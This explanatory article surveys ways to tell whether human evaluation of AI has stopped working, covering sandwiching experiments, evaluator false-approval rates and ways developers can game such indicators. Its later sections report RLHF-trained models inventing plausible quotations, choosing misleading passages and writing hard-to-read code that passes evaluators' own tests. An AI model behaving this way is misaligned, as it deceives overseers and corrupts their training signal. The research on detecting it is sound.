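# Indicators that human evaluation of AI has stopped working, and how each can be gamed

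## What it means for human evaluation of AI to stop working

In human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people judge whether an AI system's outputs are correct, good or safe. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, depend on these judgments at several stages of development. Many researchers expect the judgments to get worse as the systems come to know more than the people who check them. An indicator is a measurement meant to show whether human evaluation still works, such as the share of deliberately inserted errors that evaluators find. Gaming an indicator means making it look better, on purpose or not, without improving the evaluation.

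### Where human judgment enters

Human evaluation affects AI models most directly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has a model write several answers to the same request and pays people to rate or rank them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The method depends on the fact that people can usually judge an answer faster than they can write a good one.

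RLHF also passes on evaluators' mistakes. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to predict approval for it, and the trained model produces more of it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI models that write critiques of other models' answers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Anthropic still used preference data in the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 5, according to its *Training Data Summary* (2026), although such data can come from AI raters as well as from people.

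People judge models again before release. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous hacking ability using both automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's wider safety tests of the model included some requests from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

The newest place where human evaluation can stop working is inside AI companies, where people review the code and research that AI systems produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from these companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher says he barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic counts research as "led" by its model Claude when a human supervises, corrects course and approves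 the result, which a person can do without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### Failure as loss of discrimination

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also warns of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. One way oversight can reduce harm is error detection, in which people notice a bad output and override it. This is the part of oversight an experimenter can count, given a set of outputs whose correct answers were established independently of the evaluators being tested.

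Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 outputs, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong, and approves or rejects each.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Four quantities follow from the cells:

- Accuracy is the share of right decisions: (81 + 6) / 100 = 87%.
- The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts: 4 / 10 = 40%.
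- The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator turns down: 9 / 90 = 10%.
- Discrimination is the approval rate for correct outputs minus the approval rate for wrong ones: 90% − 40% = 50 percentage points.

Someone who approves all 100 without reading them is 90% accurate, three points higher than the evaluator who read them. But their false approval rate is 100% and their discrimination is zero.

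Human evaluation has stopped working, as the term is used here, when discrimination is zero, meaning that people approve correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. Approval then carries no information, because the proportion of correct work is the same among approved outputs as among all outputs. The evaluator in the table raised that proportion from 90% to 95% (81 of 85), while the one who approved everything left it at 90%. Negative discrimination would be worse, because approval would then be a sign of error.

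Accuracy misleads because it depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the evaluator. If *p* is the share of correct outputs, then

accuracy = *p* × (approval rate for correct outputs) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false approval rate).

The evaluator in the table scores 87% when *p* is 0.9. The same person, with the same skill, would score only 75% on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong. As models improve, *p* rises, and so does the score an evaluator would get by approving every output.

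Accuracy also combines two traits of the evaluator that signal detection theory, from psychology, separates. Sensitivity is how well someone tells good outputs from bad, and the criterion is how much doubt it takes before they reject one. A stricter colleague might approve 63 of the 90 correct outputs and 2 of the 10 wrong ones. Discrimination is again 50 points and half as many errors get through, yet accuracy falls to 71%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the criterion can move by itself, though its overseers were AI models rather than people. When the work under review came with a longer account of the checks supposedly made, the share of correct answers that the most susceptible overseer wrongly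 rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the overseers as a group still caught nearly every error.

The theory's measure of sensitivity is *d′*, which equals *z*(approval rate for correct outputs) − *z*(approval rate for wrong outputs), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The first evaluator gets 1.53 and the strict one 1.37, so *d′* can rank people differently from discrimination, the simple difference between the two rates. Both measures are zero exactly when the two rates are equal, and the simple difference is easier to read.

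Raters' overall accuracy can rise while they get worse at catching a model's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions with reference answers. In one condition, an AI assistant split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The raters' accuracy, taking the most common answer of three people, was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with it. On the questions the comparison model had got wrong, which are the ones where a human check is worth having, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. The comparison is observational, as the paper notes, so the assistant may not account for the whole drop, but anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that equal accuracy can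 hide different patterns of error, and finds that domain expertise doesn't protect against this.

The false approval rate is also worth reporting separately because the two kinds of mistake do different damage in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), which concerns an automated evaluator, explains that false approvals reinforce wrong behaviour, whereas false rejections mostly make rewards rarer and slow learning. The same should hold when the approvals come from people.

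### Slow, costly and inconsistent evaluation

Evaluation can be slow and expensive and still work. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique of a piece of code. This is only a budget problem as long as they find bugs. Evaluation fails when the time and expense lead reviewers to skim, because a reviewer who doesn't read the code properly can't tell good code from bad any better than one who can't follow it.

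Inconsistency is harder to classify because evaluators can disagree for different reasons. If each makes scattered mistakes, a majority vote can recover a good judgment from poor ones. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a different kind of disagreement, among experts who rated AI answers about mental health. On one factor, how well the answer kept to proper boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, so differences between the answers accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the ratings. Much of the rest seems to have come from the experts' differing professional frameworks, and averaging ratings based on different frameworks does not produce a correct answer. Nobody can compute discrimination in such a case until someone has settled what counts as correct.

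Agreement proves little in the other direction. Ten evaluators who all approve the same wrong output are perfectly consistent.

### Failure by degrees and by task

Human evaluation is unlikely to stop working everywhere at once. Suppose that 5 of the 10 wrong outputs in the table contained crude errors, all of which the evaluator caught, and 5 contained subtle ones, of which the evaluator caught 1. If a later model makes fewer crude mistakes, so that 9 in 10 of its errors are subtle, the evaluator's false approval rate rises from 40% to 72% and discrimination falls from 50 points to 18, even though the evaluator still catches the same share of each kind of error.

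Human accuracy varies just as much between tasks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of human decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. Without AI advice, people were right 88% of the time on whether a book review was positive or negative, but 51% of the time on whether a hotel review was genuine. About half the hotel reviews were genuine, so 51% accuracy means people called genuine reviews genuine only about two percentage points more often than they called fake ones genuine. The AI in the hotel study was a simple word-counting classifier that was right 87% of the time, so human judgment can fail on a task even when no superhuman system is involved.

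Berger and colleagues also found that when AI advice contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. This 14-point gap means people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but it was weak.

Even within one task, human raters can be less accurate than an AI overall but more accurate on some items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind on the same 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the human majority on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Someone who looked only at the overall accuracy might have stopped using human raters and lost their corrections on these sentences.

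An indicator needs a stated range of tasks and a threshold. A developer could check the claim "On changes of under 300 lines to our training code, reviewers approve more than 30% of those with a known security flaw", but "Our evaluators can no longer judge code" is too vague to check. The 30% threshold is a choice about how much error is tolerable, and it would have to be much lower for dangerous applications. If reviewers approve 4 out of 10 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of false approvals is about 12% to 74%, so a test meant to trigger a decision needs many more than 10 wrong outputs.

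### Who wants the indicator, and who measures it

A developer might promise to stop relying on human ratings, or to add other safeguards, once human evaluation fails. Such a promise means little without an observable sign of failure. Conditional promises about AI safety already exist, but Bodkin and colleagues note that their conditions have mostly concerned the AI systems, such as whether they have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out and how often people step in, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

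The developer usually does the measuring as well. It has the outputs, employs the evaluators and decides what to publish. It is also harmed by a bad result, which could slow training or delay a product. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra's hacking ability against a threshold it had written itself.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the trouble with this arrangement. In plain words: once people have something to gain from a number, they find ways of improving the number that do not improve the thing it was supposed to measure. A company that must keep false approvals under 10% can train its reviewers better, or it can test them on easier errors, and the second is cheaper. (Something similar happens inside RLHF, where optimisation pressure favours whatever evaluators approve, including the errors they miss.)

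A developer has three choices to make before it can report any indicator, and each is an opening for gaming.

The **evaluator pool** is the group evaluators are drawn from, including its expertise, training, pay and tools. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points to evidence that a benchmark score can change when the judge changes, even if the answers being judged stay the same. A developer could test its best specialists and leave the everyday rating to less experienced contractors. McAleese and colleagues instead tested contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, drawn from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data, and wrote that better human reviewers surely exist. Testing those better reviewers would have produced a higher human score but revealed little about the ratings in use.

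The false approval rate depends on which tasks are in the test. In the example with crude and subtle errors, a test built only from the crude ones gives a rate of 0%, and a test built only from the subtle ones gives 80%. McAleese and colleagues had two real sets of bugs that differed in a similar way. One held bugs that raters had noticed during ordinary work, and the other held bugs that contractors had planted to be hard to see. Bugs in the first set are easier to spot because raters had already found them unprompted.

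Human evaluators' measured accuracy depends on how their ratings are scored. In Jain and colleagues' study, the same human ratings were 75.1% accurate when counted separately and 80.6% accurate by majority vote. The study counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, and leaving those ratings out would have produced a different figure. The choice of denominator can change the result even more. The evaluator in the table let 4 errors through, which is 40% of the wrong outputs, about 5% of the approved outputs and 4% of all outputs. A careless or motivated writer could call any of these an "error rate".

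A company can produce these flattering results without acting in bad faith. Bugs that raters have already caught are in its records, while planting new ones costs money, and specialists may volunteer for a test that overworked contractors would skip. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a default that is especially easy to fall into. Developers commonly check a reward model by seeing whether it predicts human ratings held back from training. If the held-back ratings come from the same pool of people as the training data, any bias those people share is in both, and the reward model scores well by reproducing it. The score is as flattering as if someone had arranged it, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether someone did.

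## Sandwiching: whether assisted non-experts can match experts

Sandwiching is an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts or an answer key then check how well they did. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability is between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Developers expect to have models later that nobody can check, and the experiment imitates that situation with models that experts can still check. If the non-experts do as well as experts, that is some reason to trust their method where there are no experts to consult.

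### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI the year before. GPT-3 was trained on far more information about symptoms and remedies than the people who answer health questions on Reddit have seen, but by default it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. A simple program can score a game of Go by checking who won, but it can't score medical advice. People therefore have to supply the training signal, and many of them are worse judges of medical advice than the model could be.

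Cotra suggested putting such a model between a less capable and a more capable group of people, and working out how the less capable group could reproduce the other group's judgments. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than typical people but worse than experts.
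2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, retrain it or use other tools, but the experts give them no help, not even in writing.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. The experts examine the result and compare it with a model that they have carefully supervised themselves.
5. The researchers improve the non-experts' method and start again, until it works or they give up on it.

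The aim is a method that lets non-experts get steps 2 and 3 right on the first attempt. Step 3 matters because people who supervise a model beyond everyone's expertise will also have to decide for themselves when to trust it.

A commenter on Cotra's post predicted that many readers would miss the rule that makes the problem interesting, which is that the experts and their data stay out of training completely. Cotra endorsed the rule and regretted not stressing it more. The commenter also gave 80% odds that nobody would solve the problem across domains without major conceptual progress. According to a later reply, the most impressive-looking solutions would probably avoid the hard part. Cotra thought it was too early to say how hard the problem was.

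### The first test, in 2022

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to test the proposal, using a simplified version of it. Their results are dated because the model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant far weaker than current ones, but later researchers keep returning to them.

The experiment used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, which put even competent readers in the position of non-experts.

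Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting freely with the model, and then a different 100 with no help. The table gives accuracies for four of the five people on each task.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
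| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a preference model scored highest. Individuals using the model still beat this method by about ten points on both tasks, but stayed well below the expert estimates. The 90% estimate for MMLU is only a guess at how a committee of experts would do.

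This was an easier test than the one Cotra proposed. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The interface also showed the correct answer after each question, so participants learned which of their techniques worked without having to judge that themselves. Bowman and colleagues expected little of this feedback to carry over to later questions, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

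The study excluded the fifth person on each task because that person did too well alone, scoring 84% on MMLU against 57% for the others, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. This was reasonable because the design needs people who lack something the model has, but it also enlarges the gain. If the model had made no difference to the excluded person, including them would have reduced the average gain over unaided people on MMLU from 18 points to about 15.

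The model raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without it to 80% with it, somewhat above their 75% accuracy. When the four participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

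### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A participant can score higher than both the model and their own unaided attempt without being able to check any of the model's answers. The model's score is the deference baseline, the accuracy a participant would get by always accepting its answers.

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, so the deference baseline is 75%. A person knows the answers to 40 of the questions. They answer those 40 themselves and accept the model's answers on the other 60.

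- If the model's 25 errors fall evenly, 10 land among the 40 questions the person knows and 15 among the other 60. The person scores 40 + 45 = 85%.
- If all 25 errors land where the person is ignorant, the score is 40 + 35 = 75%, the same as for deferring on everything.
- If all 25 land where the person knows the answer, the score is 40 + 60 = 100%.

In general,

accuracy = *m* + *o*,

where *m* is the deference baseline and *o* is the share of all questions on which the model is wrong and the person already knows the answer. The person's ability to check an unfamiliar answer appears nowhere in this formula. The gain, *o*, also shrinks as models improve. If the model were 95% accurate and its errors still fell evenly, the same person would gain 2 points instead of 10.

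Discrimination also fails to distinguish knowledge from checking, unless the experimenter splits the questions by whether the person could answer them alone. In the even case, the person accepts all 75 correct answers and 15 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives a respectable discrimination of 40 points. But they accept every answer to the 60 questions they could not answer alone, so their discrimination on those questions is zero.

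*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment and found signs of this strategy. On MMLU, participants who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a replication by the same group, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite if skilled questioning had produced the gain. Participants who reset the conversation, which is how one cross-examines a model that sticks to its earlier mistakes, were also right less often. On QuALITY, however, people sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong.

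This evidence is correlational. Hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, however good the questioning was. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

A rough calculation from the published accuracies supports the same conclusion. If the unaided participants, who scored 57.2% on MMLU, knew some answers for certain and guessed at random among four options on the rest, they knew about 43% of the answers. Someone who knows 43% and accepts the model's direct answer on everything else would score 75.6% if the model's errors fell evenly, and the assisted participants scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, about five points below the assisted participants' score, so the conversations may have helped there. Participants found that they could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story.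 The assumptions are crude, since people can partly know an answer and the model's errors may not fall evenly, and the near-exact match on MMLU is partly luck. But a result that blind deference could have produced is weak evidence of skill at evaluation.

### Questions that participants could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues next chose questions where prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people through the website Prolific and asked each person four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four, so the deference baseline was again 75%. The model was an early OpenAI chat model (the paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its account of this study).

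Participants first answered alone and gave a probability. They then questioned the model for a median of about seven minutes per question and could revise their answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the techniques that had seemed to help in 2022, such as cross-examination after a reset. They could not search the web.

Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. With the model they reached 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). The model alone would have scored 75%. Telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

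Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They overturned 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, a false approval rate of about 62%. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the correct answers, roughly 20 points more than the share of wrong answers they accepted. They still scored below the deference baseline because correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so in addition to overturning 72 wrong answers, they rejected about 100 correct ones. On questions with two options, people beat the deference baseline only if more than half of their rejections are right, and here about four in ten were. Judgments like these could still help decide which answers to send to an expert, since an answer that participants rejected was more likely to be wrong than one picked at random.

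The model's behavior also partly explains the 72 successes. In 20 of those conversations, it produced arguments for the correct answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

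Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant, though only the group without the arguments fell significantly below 75%. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, participants who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong. But the group without the arguments did better on the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth (0.329 against 0.376, where lower is better), apparently because it deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. An experimenter could therefore make either group look better by choosing which score to report.

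Seven minutes without outside sources leaves little chance to check an answer, so another study gave people more time and internet access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. GPT-4 wrote a reasoned answer to every question, and 75% of these answers were right. Participants gave a probability before seeing the answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. For one Lojban question, where the two translations differed in a single word, the list included looking up that word in each.

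The lists did not help, as people with them scored 73% and people without them scored 74%. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The lists may also have been poor, because experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert's research usefully.

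More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their online research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, in which a person who has read a persuasive answer finds that some of its claims check out and takes this as support for its conclusion. From start to finish, participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their judgments still carried some information about which answers were correct. But a developer with struggling evaluators would naturally give them more time and better sources, and here both made people more confident in the model's wrong answers.

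### Sandwiching with simulated people

Experiments with human participants are slow and expensive, and one sandwiching study, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), used language models in most of the roles. It examined a common situation, in which someone with no programming background asks a model to build a website. It tested whether that person could get the model to produce a professional requirements document describing everything the site should do.

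Their method, scalable interactive oversight, breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. At each decision, the user answers a question from the model by choosing between options, ranking them, or saying they don't know or don't care. The system records the preference, revises the remaining questions and writes the document at the end.

In the main experiments, the non-expert was DeepSeek-R1, a language model instructed to behave like a layperson. It also had the target document, which showed what the right result looked like. The expert was another language model, Qwen3, which used an AI-written checklist to mark which of the target's requirements the new document met. Language models had also written the target documents, using material about real websites.

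With GPT-5 writing the document, the method met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% for ordinary conversation and 48% for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which worked from the opening request alone. The headline improvement of 54% is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which met 35.9% with ordinary conversation and 55.4% with the method. But Google's coding tool met 46.4% without asking the user anything. That score is the nearest equivalent here to a deference baseline, and the method's improvement over it is 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same comparison gives an improvement of less than 4%.

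Zhou and colleagues checked their stand-ins against people. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human annotators on 68% of the questions where the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable as stand-ins because they would not give "I don't know" or "I don't care" as answers. One hired non-expert used the system on ten cases, and the documents improved as they answered more questions. A single participant can't show how much results would vary between people, and the paper leaves broader studies with real users to future work.

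Even with people in every role, the experiment would measure how well non-experts can convey what they want. This ability matters for supervising AI, but it differs from the ability to notice errors in finished work, so the study provides little evidence about whether human evaluation still works.

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

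### How to get a good result without good evaluators

The simplest way to improve a sandwiching result is to recruit "non-experts" who know the subject. A developer could test oversight of chemistry answers with engineering graduates, call them non-chemists, and credit the method with what they remembered from university. Participants should therefore answer every question alone before seeing any model output, and the developer should report their assisted results separately for the questions they first got wrong or guessed. Job titles are a poor substitute for this step. In the online-research study, 16 of the 116 participants reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, but neither made a detectable difference. Any limit on how much participants may know should also be based on a separate screening test, because a developer who removes people after seeing their scores can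 choose how large the gain appears.

Even with honest recruits, a developer can raise the gain by picking questions on which the model is weak and people are strong, because the gain in the formula above is the overlap between what the model gets wrong and what people know. The participants in 2022 soon learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic. A test full of arithmetic would have given them plenty of errors to catch, but it wouldn't have measured whether they could catch errors in medicine. A developer can check for this by working out, question by question, what the participants would have scored by keeping the answers they were sure of and accepting the model's on the rest. Only a score above that figure suggests that the method adds something. Recchia and colleagues also recommend testing whether a method still works as the questions get harder and the models more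 capable, which would reveal a gain that depended on one model's gaps.

A developer can also compare assisted people only with unaided people, leaving out the model alone. In the chat study, assisted people scored 16 points above unaided people but 4 points below the deference baseline. Such losses are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The remedy is to report the deference baseline next to every result, along with discrimination, because people in the chat study fell below the baseline but could still tell good answers from bad to some extent.

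A developer can lower the baseline, which is the model's score on its own, by prompting the model badly. On MMLU in 2022, the same assisted score was 18 points above the model's when the researchers asked it directly, 14 points above when they first showed it five worked examples, and 10 points above when they used the best prompting method. Research on debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, often compares debate with a single model arguing for one answer. The experimenters tell that model to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the baseline much further, because a judge who always defers to the model scores 50%. In the harder version, open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a current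 frontier model.

### The need for someone better than the model

All of these checks assume somebody knows the right answers. Experimenters can always produce non-experts by limiting people's time or information, but they cannot produce experts who are better than the model. A correct answer key can replace the experts, and experts are useful only where they agree on what a good answer is. Without a correct key or experts who agree, nobody can tell whether the participants or the model are wrong when they disagree. A developer could then get a sound result by repeating the experiment with an older, weaker model, but the result would apply to a model it no longer sells.

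Cotra raised the problem in an appendix to her proposal. She guessed that methods that had worked in several sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of working on models better than every human, provided that no expert knowledge had slipped into the non-experts' tools. Sandwiching experiments cannot test that guess, because they require human experts who are better than the model.

It may be possible to extend this limit somewhat. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any single expert and estimates a model's accuracy from complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer instead of naming the right one. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert who doesn't know the right one can still rule out one of the three wrong ones, picked at random. When the model is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it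 chose the ruled-out option, so if it chooses ruled-out options on 5% of questions, its error rate is about 15%. The method can cover questions beyond any one expert's knowledge, but the experts' rulings still have to be correct, and it gives no estimate where none of them can rule anything out.

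## Testing evaluators on tasks with known answers

Sandwiching experiments test whether people can get good work out of a model. A more direct test of human evaluation gives people finished outputs, some correct and some wrong, and counts how many of the wrong ones they approve. The procedure has five steps:

1. A developer chooses tasks with known answers, such as programming problems that come with a full set of automatic tests.
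2. The model does the tasks, and the developer uses the known answers to sort its outputs into correct and wrong ones.
3. Evaluators approve or reject each output without knowing which group it is in or which model produced it.
4. The developer works out the approval rate for correct outputs and the false approval rate.
5. The developer repeats the test on the next model with the same tasks, the same time limit and similar evaluators.

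The warning sign is a false approval rate that rises from one model to the next while approval of correct outputs rises less. One model's rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how difficult the tasks are. The rate can rise because the new model's wrong outputs are more convincing, or because it has stopped making mistakes that are easy to spot and only the harder ones remain. A developer can separate these causes by comparing the models only on questions that both got wrong.

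### False approvals before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluators' judgments of models before and after RLHF. It appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

One task used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories used in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. Each question had two options, and the model picked one and wrote an argument for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right, so they could consult the story but not read it properly. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write their own tests and run the program on them.

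The evaluators for QuALITY were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience judged the programs.

Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, and once with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. For APPS there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was roughly how their evaluators checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

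| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that false approvals increased by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%. The overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models barely became more accurate.

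The published figures also allow a rough estimate of discrimination, which is twice the evaluators' accuracy minus 100 points when half the outputs are correct. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the model was right about half the time both before and after training, so discrimination fell from about 18 points to about 4. If the same was true with the task-specific reward, discrimination fell from about 14 points to −17, which would mean evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones.

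Evaluators' explanations help show what RLHF changed. The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, it made up more plausible quotations and statistics, chose passages that seemed to support the wrong option, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The retrained programming model's code was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first. In one example, the original model's incorrect program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but an evaluator could see from its clear structure that it missed a case. The retrained model's program passed only 33% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all three tests that the evaluator wrote.

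The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the retrained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The comparison of false approvals used only questions that both versions of a model had got wrong, about 100 per setting, so the result did not simply reflect the retrained model's remaining errors being on harder questions.

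As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models using the true answers as the reward, instead of an imitation of human judgment. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. Flaws in the reward therefore seem to have caused the effect, but the control does not show whether ordinary RLHF has flaws of the same kind and size.

### The dispute over the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup could explain much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the QuALITY training with the Chatbot Arena reward, each trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

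The code suggests this happened because neither the reward model nor the model in training saw the full story. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can still learn to be persuasive even though it can rarely learn to answer correctly.

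On APPS, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense code that is hard for people to read, but they did not rerun the programming experiment.

They did repair the QuALITY setup with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so the sign that the model was exploiting the reward had disappeared.

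It is less clear which repair mattered. When Chandna and colleagues hid and shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected. But it no longer fell while the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions were enough to remove that pattern. This result contradicts the critique's own summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing story text.

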